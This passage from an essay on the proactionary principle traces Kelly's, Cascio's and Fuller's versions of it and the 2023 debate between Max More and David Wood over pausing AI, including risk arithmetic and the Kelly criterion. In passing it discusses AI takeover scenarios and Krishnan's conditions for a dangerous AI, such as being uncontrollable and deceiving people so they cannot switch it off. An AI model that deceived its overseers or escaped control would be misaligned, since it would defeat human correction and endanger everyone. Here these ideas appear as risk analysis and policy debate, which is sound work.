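Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, reduced More's ten components to five in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an essay on his own site. He spelled the name with a hyphen to distinguish his version, which he thought More might not recognise. Under Kelly's rules, people should:

1. anticipate a technology's effects with every available tool, from controlled experiments to science fiction
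2. keep testing the technology for as long as anyone uses it
3. rank the risks, putting proven ones before hypothetical ones and treating natural risks like technological ones
4. compensate people quickly for actual harm
5. find better uses for a harmful technology instead of banning it

Kelly kept More's advice on forecasting, later review and priorities, and made restitution a separate rule. He dropped the burden of proof and the proportionality test, which determine when a restriction is justified. He had little need for them because he believed that prohibition does not work.

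Kelly argued for continual testing because of what he called second-order effects. Early motorists worried that the engine might explode or the brakes fail. The larger harms, such as pollution, road deaths and long commutes, came from millions of cars together, and no trial with a few cars would have revealed them. He concluded that nobody can ever declare a technology "proven safe". He included aspirin, because people now live longer and take it alongside newer drugs.

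If a technology's worst effects appear only once it is nearly everywhere, there is good reason to keep watching it after its release, but people will discover those effects when it is hardest to withdraw, which was Collingridge's worry. Kelly would redirect the technology instead. For instance, he wanted to move DDT from spraying crops to protecting households against malaria. He had reviewed past bans and found that most only pushed a technology into another place or use. Yet even a temporary ban can be worthwhile if people use the time to develop a defence, and redirection works only while someone still controls the technology.

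### Cascio's reversibility principle

Cascio was dissatisfied with both the precautionary and the proactionary principle, and published his own rule on the site WorldChanging on 6 March 2006, according to Wikipedia's *Proactionary principle*. The blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes it in full. For beneficial technologies whose harms are uncertain but possibly significant, Cascio called for "a strong bias towards the ability to step back" if harm becomes more likely. Decision-makers must still count the benefits they lose by holding back, as More demanded. Cascio wanted breeders to design GM crops that could be removed from the environment if problems emerged, and he leaned towards holding back any GM food that might do serious or irreversible harm.

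More had told decision-makers to prioritise immediate, certain and irreversible threats, without saying which of these qualities matters most when they conflict. Cascio ranked irreversibility first. A town following his rule would protect its groundwater from permanent ruin before dealing with a food additive it could withdraw next year. The rule does not always favour caution. A government can usually lift a ban more easily than it can recall an organism from the wild, but it cannot bring back patients who died waiting for a banned drug.

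Cascio asked whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can predict outcomes well enough to judge, and he offered the rule only as a heuristic. The blogger added that companies will not give up profitable products, black markets will supply whatever governments forbid, and armies never relinquish weapons. So a step that engineers could easily undo may still be permanent in practice, because powerful people benefit from it.

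### From left and right to down and up

Fuller holds a chair in social epistemology, the study of how a society should organise the pursuit of knowledge. He thought More had named one side of a coming political conflict. In his May 2012 Project Syndicate essay, *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, Fuller (2012) argued that the political axis could rotate 90 degrees. Left and right are both uneasy coalitions, and he expected each to split and recombine with half of the other.

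| | Precautionary ("down", or Green) | Proactionary ("up", or Black) |
|---|---|---|
| From the old right | Traditionalists | Libertarians |
| From the old left | Communitarians | Technocrats |

*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces the image of "up" to the futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, who published a manifesto for "Up-Wingers" in 1973. Black stands for the sky beyond the atmosphere. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller cited the Pope's environmentalism as a sign of the new "down" alliance, since it looked progressive but aimed to restore a natural order. He admitted that agreement among elites was a long way from winning elections.

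The prediction became the opening chapter of *The Proactionary Imperative*, published in July 2014, which Fuller wrote with Veronika Lipińska, a lawyer, to give transhumanism an intellectual foundation (Fuller and Lipińska, 2014). Hauskeller (2015), in *Book Review Symposium*, and David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, The Proactionary Imperative*, reviewed it for the journal *Sociology*. David and Meredith doubted that the divisions were new, because romantic socialists had quarrelled with technocratic Fabians, and Whigs with Tories, long before anyone proposed to edit genes. They also thought that left and right would stop mattering only if scarcity ended, for example if machines could print medicine, food and houses for everyone. That seems correct, since two people who both want to settle Mars can still disagree about who should own it.

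The axis is also hard to apply to people whose views depend on the technology. Holbrook and Briggle pointed out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about solar and wind power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are even harder for Fuller to place, since they wanted life extension and space settlement as much as any Up-Winger but feared superintelligence. Fuller allowed that people start from one pole and then bargain. But Yudkowsky reached his view of AI by estimating how likely the technology was to kill everyone, a question his general attitude to risk does not settle, rather than by compromising with environmentalists.

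### Playing God

*Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013) includes emails from March 2013 in which Fuller explained that precautionary and proactionary people disagree about humanity's purpose. In his account, the precautionary person sees humanity as part of nature and finds meaning in appreciating that, while the proactionary person thinks nature has no meaning until people put it to use. Fuller asked whether humans are animals with oversized brains or "deities in need of more resources".

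He meant the word "deities" fairly literally. Critics of biotechnology often accuse scientists of playing God. Fuller and Lipińska accepted the description and rejected the reproach, in a chapter subtitled "discovering the art of God-playing". David and Meredith, who describe them as Unitarian Christians, summarise an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced beings with consciousness and reason, and these give humans a special moral status.
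2. That status carries both a right and an obligation for humans to enhance themselves.
3. The transfiguration of Jesus from man into God was an invitation to all people to become divine.
4. Through science people come to know the mind of God, and through technology they remake the world accordingly.

On this view, people who leave nature alone out of humility are declining an invitation that they ought to accept.

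David and Meredith replied that Christians have understood God in several ways, including as a clockmaker whose design scientists uncover and as a presence in nature whom people serve as stewards. A Christian who chooses stewardship can reach nearly the opposite conclusion about genetic engineering. "Given options, none is 'imperative'," they wrote. They also found it rather heretical to suppose that people could become like gods in this life.

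An atheist has even less reason to accept the argument. More's principle required no theology, only the premise that freedom to innovate is very valuable. But that premise supports leaving people free to innovate, and Fuller wanted to show that they ought to do so.

### Recovering eugenics

The next chapter is subtitled "recovering the science of eugenics". Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. In the twentieth century governments sterilised people by force in its name, and Nazi Germany murdered people it considered unfit. Fuller and Lipińska rejected the oppressive and murderous forms but wanted to keep the idea that people can deliberately promote good biological characteristics. According to New Books Network's *Steve Fuller, "The Proactionary Imperative"*, they suggested that people might treat their genes "as a capital investment".

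Fuller and Lipińska called one of their proposals "hedgenomics", by analogy with hedge funds. People who share a genetic condition would pool their resources so that they, rather than a company, had the power to improve their lives. Fuller and Lipińska also wanted to extend intellectual property to the human genome as a defence against private ownership. David and Meredith saw a paradox in this. If the genes pass straight into the public domain to keep companies from owning them, there seems to be no reason to call them intellectual property. They also complained that everyone would be free to invest economic and biological capital in research, however little they knew about it. A company would usually know far more about the value of a gene than the person carrying it.

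Any programme for promoting good characteristics needs a way to identify them. In the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (2014), Lauren Griffith asked Fuller which tests he relied on to rank people. She objected that scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, reflect neighbourhood wealth. A wealthy family could then mistake its advantages for good genes.

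David and Meredith noted that the distinction between liberating and oppressive eugenics "remains contested". A voluntary gene pool is very different from forced sterilisation, but the distinction is especially hard to maintain in Fuller's scheme, because a state that considers enhancement an obligation will struggle to stay neutral towards parents who refuse it. Fuller also told the Breakthrough Institute that he had "no principled objection to the coercive exercise of power", provided those in power state a positive goal by which others can judge them, a condition many eugenicists of the last century would have met.

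Some readers thought the book improved on Fuller's earlier work. In Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, a writer who had accused Fuller of an amoral reading of history found this book by far his most "morally anchored". David and Meredith also thought it worthwhile to reimagine justice in a future where people differ more than they do now, a problem most libertarian transhumanists had left to the market.

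### A welfare state for risk-takers

In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) presented the political part of his scheme to the European centre-left. He complained that defenders of the welfare state had relied too much on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and concluded that they would want to make sure their fate was not too bad. Fuller thought this reasoning rested on fear. He wanted the state to prepare people to seize opportunities, and he wanted the proactionary principle to be the default in legislation.

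Fuller argued that successful innovations benefit other people more than the innovator, so everyone alive is indebted to earlier risk-takers and should take comparable risks in return, with better monitoring of the results and compensation for "those violated in the process". He wrote that only entrepreneurs currently have a licence to be openly proactionary, and only to make money. A proactionary state would extend that attitude to everyone. According to Scientific American's *Steve Fuller and the Value of Intellectual Provocation*, he also wanted to relax ethical restrictions so that people could volunteer for risky enhancement experiments.

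His most demanding proposal was that people treat everything they value as negotiable, "including their own lives". The state would reward risk-takers in ways that gave them a legacy even if they died in an experiment.

It is less clear what would happen to a volunteer who survived with a disability. Holbrook and Briggle understood Fuller to want a state that rewards risk-taking and protects citizens from its bad results. But Fuller wrote in the 2014 essay that proactionaries want a world where people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" and instead receive recognition for having done what they could. Perhaps he meant that bystanders would receive money and risk-takers mainly honour. If so, the scheme would suit people with savings, but a poor volunteer who could no longer work would need an income. Without one, risk-taking would remain a privilege of the wealthy,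 and Fuller wanted to end that privilege. He had wondered whether entrepreneurs are so comfortable with risk because they were already wealthy.

### Fuller and More compared

Fuller cited More as the source of the principle, but the two men would give governments quite different instructions.

| | More | Fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | A liberty | Close to a duty |
| The state | Must justify each restriction | Promotes and rewards risk-taking, and may coerce people for a positive goal |
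| Losses | The producer or user responsible pays the victims | Bystanders receive compensation, and risk-takers receive recognition |
| People who prefer safety | May make their own informed tradeoffs where feasible | Should learn to accept more risk |

Fuller made the difference over duty explicit in a later essay, *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (2018), where he wanted to move innovation "from something permitted (perhaps incentivized) to something obligated". He would extend the legal idea of negligence to cover a failure to promote people's capacity to innovate. His example was the slogan of an American college fund, "A mind is a terrible thing to waste", which implies that society ought to educate the young. That duty falls on governments, and many people who dislike risk would accept it. It is very different from an obligation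 to offer one's own body for an experiment. But Fuller had also said that progress can be measured by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risk, and by that measure a cautious citizen would hold progress back.

More would have resisted this, since he rejected coercion and doubted that experts could direct a society. Fuller thought welfare states had never been as gentle as they looked. They had taxed people, nationalised health and education, and sometimes imposed invasive policies, and he considered this more proactionary than precautionary.

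More and Fuller also had different ideas of what makes up for a loss. More wanted the responsible party to compensate the victim. Fuller wanted compensation too, but he added in the 2014 dialogue that the winners may be "others with whom we identify", including people in the future. A dying volunteer might take comfort in the patients who will benefit, but this works only for someone who identifies with the winners. If officials may assume that a victim does, they can justify almost any sacrifice by pointing to benefits for future people.

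### Whether such principles can guide policy

Holbrook and Briggle, two philosophers who write about science policy, thought that neither principle tells officials what to do. In *Knowledge kills action*, they argued that either can mask a decision already made for other reasons. Fuller had written that precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcome, while proactionary ones pursue the best opportunity. But the worst outcome of fracking is polluted water to an environmentalist and a poor return to an investor, so both could call themselves precautionary when the environmentalist demands a ban and the investor demands more wells.

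They also likened the precautionary attitude, as Fuller described it, to maximin (choosing the option with the best worst case) and the proactionary one to maximax (choosing the option with the best best case). An invented example shows how both differ from More's rule. Suppose a new technology has a 40% chance of being safe, and a regulator scores the outcomes as follows.

| Choice | If safe | If unsafe | Expected value |
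|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a limited trial | +50 | −10 | +14 |
| Release it everywhere | +100 | −100 | −20 |

Maximin favours the ban and maximax favours general release, although release has the lowest expected value. Max More told decision-makers to weigh probability and magnitude, so he would probably choose the trial, as would a moderate defender of precaution. This supports Holbrook and Briggle's claim that the two principles lie on a continuum and that only exaggerated versions of them are opposites. They noted that More's proportionality test leaves plenty of room for restrictions.

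They wanted people to discuss a "burden of risk" instead of the burden of proof, case by case and with both sides present. The parties would settle who must pay for the missing research, who would bear which possible harms, and who would repair the damage. With fracking, this discussion would show that the company collects the profits while its neighbours may lose their water.

In March 2013, Holbrook and Fuller debated an earlier version of the paper by email. Holbrook objected that Fuller and Lipińska were bringing in "a particular philosophy", with the future of humanity already decided. Fuller agreed that principles do not decide cases by themselves. He replied that a judge weighs them against each other, and that the important thing is which one the judge starts from. For example, someone can presume that fracking is bad until the industry shows that the damage will be minimal, or good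 until its opponents show that damage is probable. Fuller thought this choice also expresses a view of where society should go. In 2018 he still treated the two principles as opposites, "for purposes of normative clarity".

Fuller was right that a starting presumption is needed, because a discussion of the burden of risk may end without agreement, and the drilling must then either go ahead or stop. But Holbrook and Briggle had the stronger argument about policy, because nobody can work out from a view of human destiny whether a well will leak or how much compensation the neighbours should receive.

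### Fuller on superintelligence

Fuller wrote little about AI in these years. His main statement is a short essay, *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks—or Transhumanism*, which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published in 2014 and the IEET ran in September 2015. It responds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which includes a scenario where an AI whose goal is to produce paper clips takes over the planet and destroys humanity almost incidentally. Fuller found this idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom concentrated on preventing the worst instead of considering what a radical change might make possible.

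Fuller thought a disaster that killed many people, but not everyone, was much more likely than extinction. His model was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who planned for the aftermath of a nuclear war. Fuller credited such planning with useful results even though the war never came. The internet, for example, came out of the Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact after an attack.

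Preparing for partial disasters is sensible and compatible with trying to prevent total ones. But the Cold War is weak evidence that people can benefit from catastrophe, because the benefits Fuller described went to a world that had avoided one. His examples of partial loss were nuclear war and climate change, neither of which pursues a goal. A machine that treated people as obstacles to its goal would have no obvious reason to stop after removing half of them.

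Fuller also objected that Bostrom drew too sharp a line between humans and machines. If people merge with computers or move their minds into them, humanity might outlive the species *Homo sapiens*. On that view, the end of human bodies need not be a total loss. This is an important disagreement about value, but it makes extinction less worrying only if the successors preserve something Fuller cares about, which the paper-clip machine would not.

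In March 2016 the IEET published a second essay, in which Fuller observed that fear of AI had given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life". He noted that Bostrom did not want to stop AI research, but that some observers had begun to wonder whether stopping it would be better. Fuller compared their reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of eternal damnation is supposed to outweigh all ordinary doubts about God. He denied that people are powerful enough to build a weapon that could annihilate humanity, and believed they could recover from any mistake made in the normal course of science.

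The comparison with Pascal does not work against Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because neither thought the probability was tiny. Fuller gave no estimate and no argument that such a machine is impossible. His claim about human power also does not fully address the fear, which was about what a machine might do once it was more capable than its makers. He returned to AI with fifteen co-authors in *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a set of responses to ChatGPT-4 from philosophers and scholars of education.

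In the welfare-state essay, Fuller pictured humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes "but loses affordably". Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth after ten bets is about six times what she began with, but she has a 99.4% chance of being ruined. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time and wins six of the ten bets, she ends up about 22% richer, and no run of losses can take everything. By Fuller's own standard, then, humanity should never bet its survival, and he could recommend boldness about AI only because he believed that survival was not at stake.

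### A risk imposed on everyone

If that belief is wrong, Fuller's version leaves people harmed by innovation with two protections, consent and compensation. Consent works well for an experimental gene therapy, which anyone who dislikes the odds can refuse, but nobody can opt out of a technology that endangers the whole planet. Fuller wanted people to accept risks freely and knowledgeably, so a company that risked everyone's life without asking would fail his test.

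Asking everyone would also be difficult. If the project needed unanimous agreement, any one of 8 billion people could veto it, which would be stricter than anything the Wingspread group proposed. If it needed only a majority, everyone else would have to run the risk against their will. Democracies often impose unwanted policies on minorities, but the losing side usually survives and can campaign to reverse them. Future generations would have no vote at all. More's components give people a hearing but no veto, and they call for individual choice only "whenever feasible", so they would not require it here, where it isn't feasible.

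Whether victims can be compensated after a disaster depends on its size. Fuller illustrated Kahn's thinking with a war that kills between a quarter and a half of humanity. If an accident killed a quarter of humanity and each death required $1 million in compensation, the total would be $2,000 trillion. That is nearly twenty years of world output, and it would be due just as output collapsed. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, or to honour the legacy of the risk-takers as Fuller wanted.

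Developers could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Later writers proposed related insurance schemes for AI. Suppose everyone would accept a small risk of death at a rate of $1 million per life, which means $1,000 for a 1-in-1,000 risk. The table shows what a developer would owe 8 billion people.

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8 billion |
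| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |

A very rich company might afford the smallest total if the technology were valuable enough, while the largest is most of the world's output for a year and would amount to a ban. The scheme is attractive because the price rises with the danger and no official has to forbid anything. But the same rate would not suit everyone, since many people would refuse a 1% chance of death at any price. The payments would also give nothing to people not yet born. Finally, the scheme needs an agreed probability. If the developer says one in a million and its critics say one in a hundred, the bill changes by a factor of 10,000, and someone must decide whose estimate to use when the evidence cannot settle it.

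## Max More and David Wood on pausing AI, 2023

In March 2023, people began campaigning publicly over whose estimate of the danger to use. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the halt had to be worldwide and indefinite.

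Not every transhumanist agreed with him. On 6 April the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *AI Apocalypse* (2023) contrasted Max More's view with his. By June More had published an essay on the subject, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. David Wood, a British futurist and fellow transhumanist, raised three objections to it on 23 June in a blog post, *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), and More replied in a comment there three days later.

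### Guilty until proven innocent

The pause letter put the burden of proof on AI developers, almost exactly reversing More's position. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares, who ran the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. They wanted laboratories to build powerful AI only once they were "confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof that prosecutors must meet in criminal trials.

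More used the same comparison to criticize precautionary regulations, writing in his essay that they treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent". He also repeated his old complaint that they forbid trial and error. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) defended OpenAI on similar grounds that June, arguing that getting everything right on the first try would take superhuman foresight.

The letter was milder than the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" suggests. A footnote to the phrase cites the OECD's AI principles, which ask only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A car can meet that standard even though everyone knows that some of its drivers will die. The signatories also wanted greater confidence for systems with larger potential effects, which is close to More's idea of proportion. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained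 that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. Laboratories could have kept learning by trial and error with systems up to GPT-4's level.

The signatories first asked the laboratories to pause voluntarily, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if a voluntary pause could not happen quickly. More places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others, so a company that chooses to pause does not have to meet it. His complaint about precautionary regulation applies only to the government moratorium.

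### Liability instead of a Department of AI

More accepted some caution, and the last part of his essay lists measures that he said would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He wanted to "hold creators and users of AI accountable" through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through common-law remedies, property and contract law, insurance and other ways of compensating people for accidents. He had earlier proposed the same approach as a substitute for prohibiting other technologies.

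The pause letter also asked for liability. In July 2026 the same institute published model legislation, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, to bring the most capable AI models under American states' product liability laws. Developers had been arguing that those laws do not cover their models, and courts were unsure whether a model is a product. The "existing liability" that More relied on in 2023 was therefore less settled than it sounds, and the institute was trying to fix a weakness in both his remedy and its own.

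Product liability has a practical advantage over inspecting companies. According to Lawfare, it focuses on defects in the product, so nobody has to supervise the developer's often opaque practices, and the prospect of paying for avoidable harm gives the developer a reason to design safely from the start. But it applies only after a company has released a product and someone has been harmed. The signatories wanted to stop models during training, before there is anything to recall or anyone to compensate. Recall is also limited because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Insurance helps least of all against extinction, a problem that other writers soon tried to address.

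More especially wanted to avoid "a central Department of AI or similar", which he called the first thing most people think of. The signatories had asked for "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", along with audits, certification and the tracking of large computing facilities. More replied that regulation by such a department is practically always harmful because of the incentives its officials face, and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. He recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how officials and interest groups use government for their own advantage, and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

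The nuclear example and the warning about capture describe different failures. Critics of nuclear regulation mostly complain that it is too strict. *Radical Optionality* mentions hundreds of thousands of people who probably died early from air pollution because regulation kept nuclear power from replacing dirtier fuels. A captured regulator is usually too lenient with established companies and strict only with newcomers. Anyone who fears extinction should worry about capture even more than Max More did, since the established companies train the most powerful models. But capture is a weaker objection to a flat limit on training, like the one the letter proposed, than to a department that licenses one model at a time, because a flat limit leaves officials less discretion to misuse.

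A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* replied to arguments of this kind that advocates of regulation, including Yudkowsky, know governments often regulate badly but believe the world would be in even greater danger without any attempt. That answer is sufficient if the danger is large, but if it is tiny, a badly run agency could easily do more harm than the technology. The argument about institutions therefore depends on how probable the danger is.

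### A third way across the river

Wood first objected that More offered only two choices, to stop because advanced AI is frightening or to hurry because its benefits are enormous. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a lush valley and gleaming peaks beyond a river, with a swamp along the bank that may hide predators. They can turn back, rush in, or take the time to study the ground, find a narrower place and build a bridge. He called the last option responsible development and thought it the most likely way to reach the peaks.

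More denied that he had offered such a choice, and the evidence supports him. He pointed out that someone who wanted the benefits as fast as possible would exempt AI companies from liability, and he had proposed the opposite. "The Proactionary Principle helps to determine the most reasonable level of cautionary measures," he wrote. The principle starts from a presumption in favour of innovation, but it does not tell people to be careless.

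Other transhumanists fit Wood's description better. The newsletter Turing Church opposes any ban on AI research, partly because armies, companies and criminals would continue in secret. More fundamentally, it argues that AIs are "our mind children in embryo", whom people must help towards a cosmic destiny. Someone who believes that has little reason to look for a safer way to develop AI, because creating the machines is itself the goal. More's case, by contrast, rests on what people stand to gain and on how agencies behave, and new evidence about either could change his conclusion.

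Wood's point does apply to how the debate was going in 2023. The letter was also a search for a bridge, as it proposed a six-month pause and expressed hope for "a long AI summer" in which society could adapt. It would be unfair to call the letter an attempt to stop AI, and equally unfair to call More's essay a demand for haste.

### Eight conditions multiplied

The second objection was about arithmetic. In his essay More had quoted the blogger Rohit Krishnan, who proposed a formula for the probability of "scary AI" in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Krishnan modelled it on the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Drake multiplied a series of factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets with life. Krishnan multiplied the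 probabilities that an AI:

1. has real intelligence
2. is agentic, meaning that it has goals of its own and acts on them
3. can act effectively in the world
4. is uncontrollable
5. is unique, so that no rival AIs hold it in check
6. has an alien morality
7. improves itself
8. is deceptive, so that people do not see the danger in time to switch it off
9. develops fast, which leaves no time to test and correct it

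Wood's list of the conditions in More's essay has the first eight. If all eight are necessary, independent of one another and 50% likely, the probability of disaster is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

A person who assigns each condition a 50% chance therefore gets a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. It rises to 5.8% if each condition has a 70% chance, and to 43% at 90%. Even a 0.4% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected toll of about 30 million.

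The weakest assumption is that the conditions are independent. A highly intelligent AI is more likely than a stupid one to deceive people, improve itself and escape control, so these conditions tend to come true together. The correct method is to multiply the probabilities of each condition given all the earlier ones. If real intelligence has a 50% chance, and each of the seven later conditions has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24%, which is sixty times the first result.

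Krishnan saw the problem but wrote that anyone estimating one factor would naturally keep the others in mind. He was therefore not very worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each a middling probability. That defence works for people who really do estimate each stage given the others. But he also conceded that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he took from finance, so he limited his formula to AI that is "smart enough" and excluded an AI so clever that people are like dust beside it. Yudkowsky fears something much closer to the case Krishnan excluded.

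Some of the conditions are not clearly necessary either. Krishnan noted arguments that several AIs might coordinate, in which case uniqueness would not matter. A condition also drops out of the calculation once it has come true. Krishnan wrote when ChatGPT was, in his words, "entirely reactive", and a reader today would rate the second condition much more likely. If each condition has a 50% chance, removing one doubles the result, so removing three of the eight raises it from 0.4% to about 3%. Max More, however, has since become more doubtful about the first condition. According to Turing Church, he doubts that current kinds of model will lead to superintelligence.

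Krishnan was less dismissive of concerns about AI safety than his formula might suggest. They seemed silly to him when he began the exercise, but just listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people with those concerns.

### Four routes added

Wood thought that multiplying was the wrong operation. An AI might cause a catastrophe because somebody misconfigured or hacked it, because its design was flawed, because it met conditions its makers had not expected, or because it interacted badly with other AIs. He grouped such failures into four families and argued that their probabilities add up. If any one of four independent routes leads to disaster, and each has a 5% chance, the probability of disaster is

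1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 18.5%

This is a little less than the 20% that addition gives, because addition double-counts the cases in which two routes both end in disaster. It also assumes that the routes are independent. If the same careless company would cause all four failures or none, the total is only 5%. When events tend to happen together, assuming independence overstates the risk from a list of routes, whereas it understates the risk from a list of conditions.

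| What disaster requires | Probability of each | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All eight conditions | 50% | 0.4% |
| All eight conditions | 90% | 43% |
| Any one of four routes | 5% | 18.5% |
| At least two of four failures | 5% | 1.4% |

The last row is relevant because Wood did not stick to adding. Later in the same post he wrote that a combination of adverse developments in two or more factors would end humanity. If disaster requires at least two failures, part of the calculation is multiplication, and the risk is much smaller than he implied.

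A complete estimate uses both methods. It multiplies probabilities along a single route, which is right if every step is necessary and each probability takes account of the earlier steps. It adds probabilities across separate routes, with a correction for overlap, which is right if each route is sufficient by itself. Four independent routes give a total risk of 41% if each has three 50% steps, but only 1.6% if each has eight. The risk therefore can't be judged high just because there are several routes, or low just because there are several necessary steps.

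More took this objection the most seriously of the three. He said he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" while writing and, after explaining it, had listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster instead of using it. He still thought this mostly appropriate for AI doom specifically. For the full range of AI risks, he accepted that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense", and he promised to clarify the point.

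Replacing the conditions with obstacles changes less than it seems to. If each obstacle would be enough to prevent disaster, disaster happens only if all of them fail, and its probability is again a product. Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision, but a reader of a long list of obstacles is still likely to conclude that the danger is negligible. That conclusion would be just as wrong if one powerful AI could overcome most of the obstacles together.

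More also suggested that he and Wood had been discussing different risks, with More considering the death of everyone and Wood considering everything else. This is only partly right, because Wood was writing about catastrophe and ruin, and some of the routes he described could kill everyone without meeting More's conditions. For example, a hacker could use an obedient AI to make a plague, even if the AI had no alien morality. To justify applying his method to AI doom, More would have had to show that only one route leads there, or that the others stop short of extinction.

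### Harm and ruin

In his third objection, Wood distinguished local failures, which cause only "harm", from failures that could be global and cause "ruin". Yudkowsky had argued for the same distinction on the Extropians' list in 2005, and Taleb built it into his version of the precautionary principle. Wood agreed with More that people should let local errors happen and learn from them, but he wanted "a different mentality" where a failure could be global. He saw no reason why regulation could not treat the two differently.

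More said that this would need a longer discussion and gave a short answer about agencies. He wrote that it is easy to say regulation need not be harmful, but experience repeatedly shows otherwise. That is a fair challenge to Wood, who named no agency that had got the balance right. But it does not answer the distinction itself, because bad incentives at a regulator do not make trial and error safer when a single error could be the last.

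Nuclear power fits Wood's argument at least as well as More's. Reactor accidents have been terrible for the regions around them, but the rest of the world survived and engineers learned from them. In Wood's terms, they are harm rather than ruin. If regulators made nuclear power too expensive by guarding against such accidents at almost any cost, they mistakenly treated harm as ruin. A regulator who distinguished the two would have been more lenient with reactors. The example offers little guidance on how to treat a technology that could ruin everything.

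The laboratories did not pause, and they have since trained models much more powerful than GPT-4 without a global catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions that the next generation of models would bring disaster. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, and several generations of models could appear safe before one caused a catastrophe.

### How much disagreement was left

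More wrote, "I'm not sure how much we really disagree," and on practical measures he had a point. Wood's post ended by calling for deeper study of ruinous scenarios, past regulation and its failures, AI's unprecedented features, and ways to make a safe outcome more likely. More observed that none of this was incompatible with his own proposals. If anything, More's list was stricter, because liability and recall constrain companies in a way that further study does not.

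More and Wood differ on what should happen when the studies are inconclusive. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a far more capable model, and the best investigators can only put the chance that it kills everyone between 0.1% and 10%. Under More's presumption, the critics have not made their case, so the laboratory goes ahead, with insurance and the threat of lawsuits as safeguards. Wood's analogy of the travellers presumably implies that the laboratory should wait and keep looking for a safe way to proceed.

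Yudkowsky had urged Max More eighteen years earlier to make an exception for such a case. More did not make one, and wrote that "the proactionary approach applies to all AI risks, not just AI doom". Wood never specified how small the risk of ruin would have to be before the travellers could cross. They will never reach the valley if they wait until the risk is zero, and he would have to justify any other figure, which he did not do.

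## Betting and insurance arguments for restraint, from 2023

In 2023 other writers who generally favour free innovation tried to justify restraint on AI from premises that More could share. The blogger Scott Alexander started from the mathematics of gambling. Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, started from property rights, and Robin Hanson from liability law.

### Staking everything

In March 2023 Alexander replied to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had warned against repeating with AI the mistake that activists had made with nuclear power. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, thought that reviews meant to prevent harm from new housing had made homes unaffordable, and considered technology as a whole a great bet. But he denied that a run of good bets justifies staking everything on the next one.

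He relied on the Kelly criterion, a rule for a gambler who wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose she wins an even-money bet with probability *p* and stakes a share *f* of her money each time. In the long run, her money grows at the logarithmic rate

*g* = *p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, so with a 75% chance of winning she should stake half her money.

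| Share staked each round | Average gain per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | Ruin |

Staking everything each round gives her the highest average gain but also the highest chance of ruin. She has money left after ten rounds only if she wins all ten, so her chance of ruin is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The average is high only because she ends with 1,024 times her original money in the other 6% of cases.

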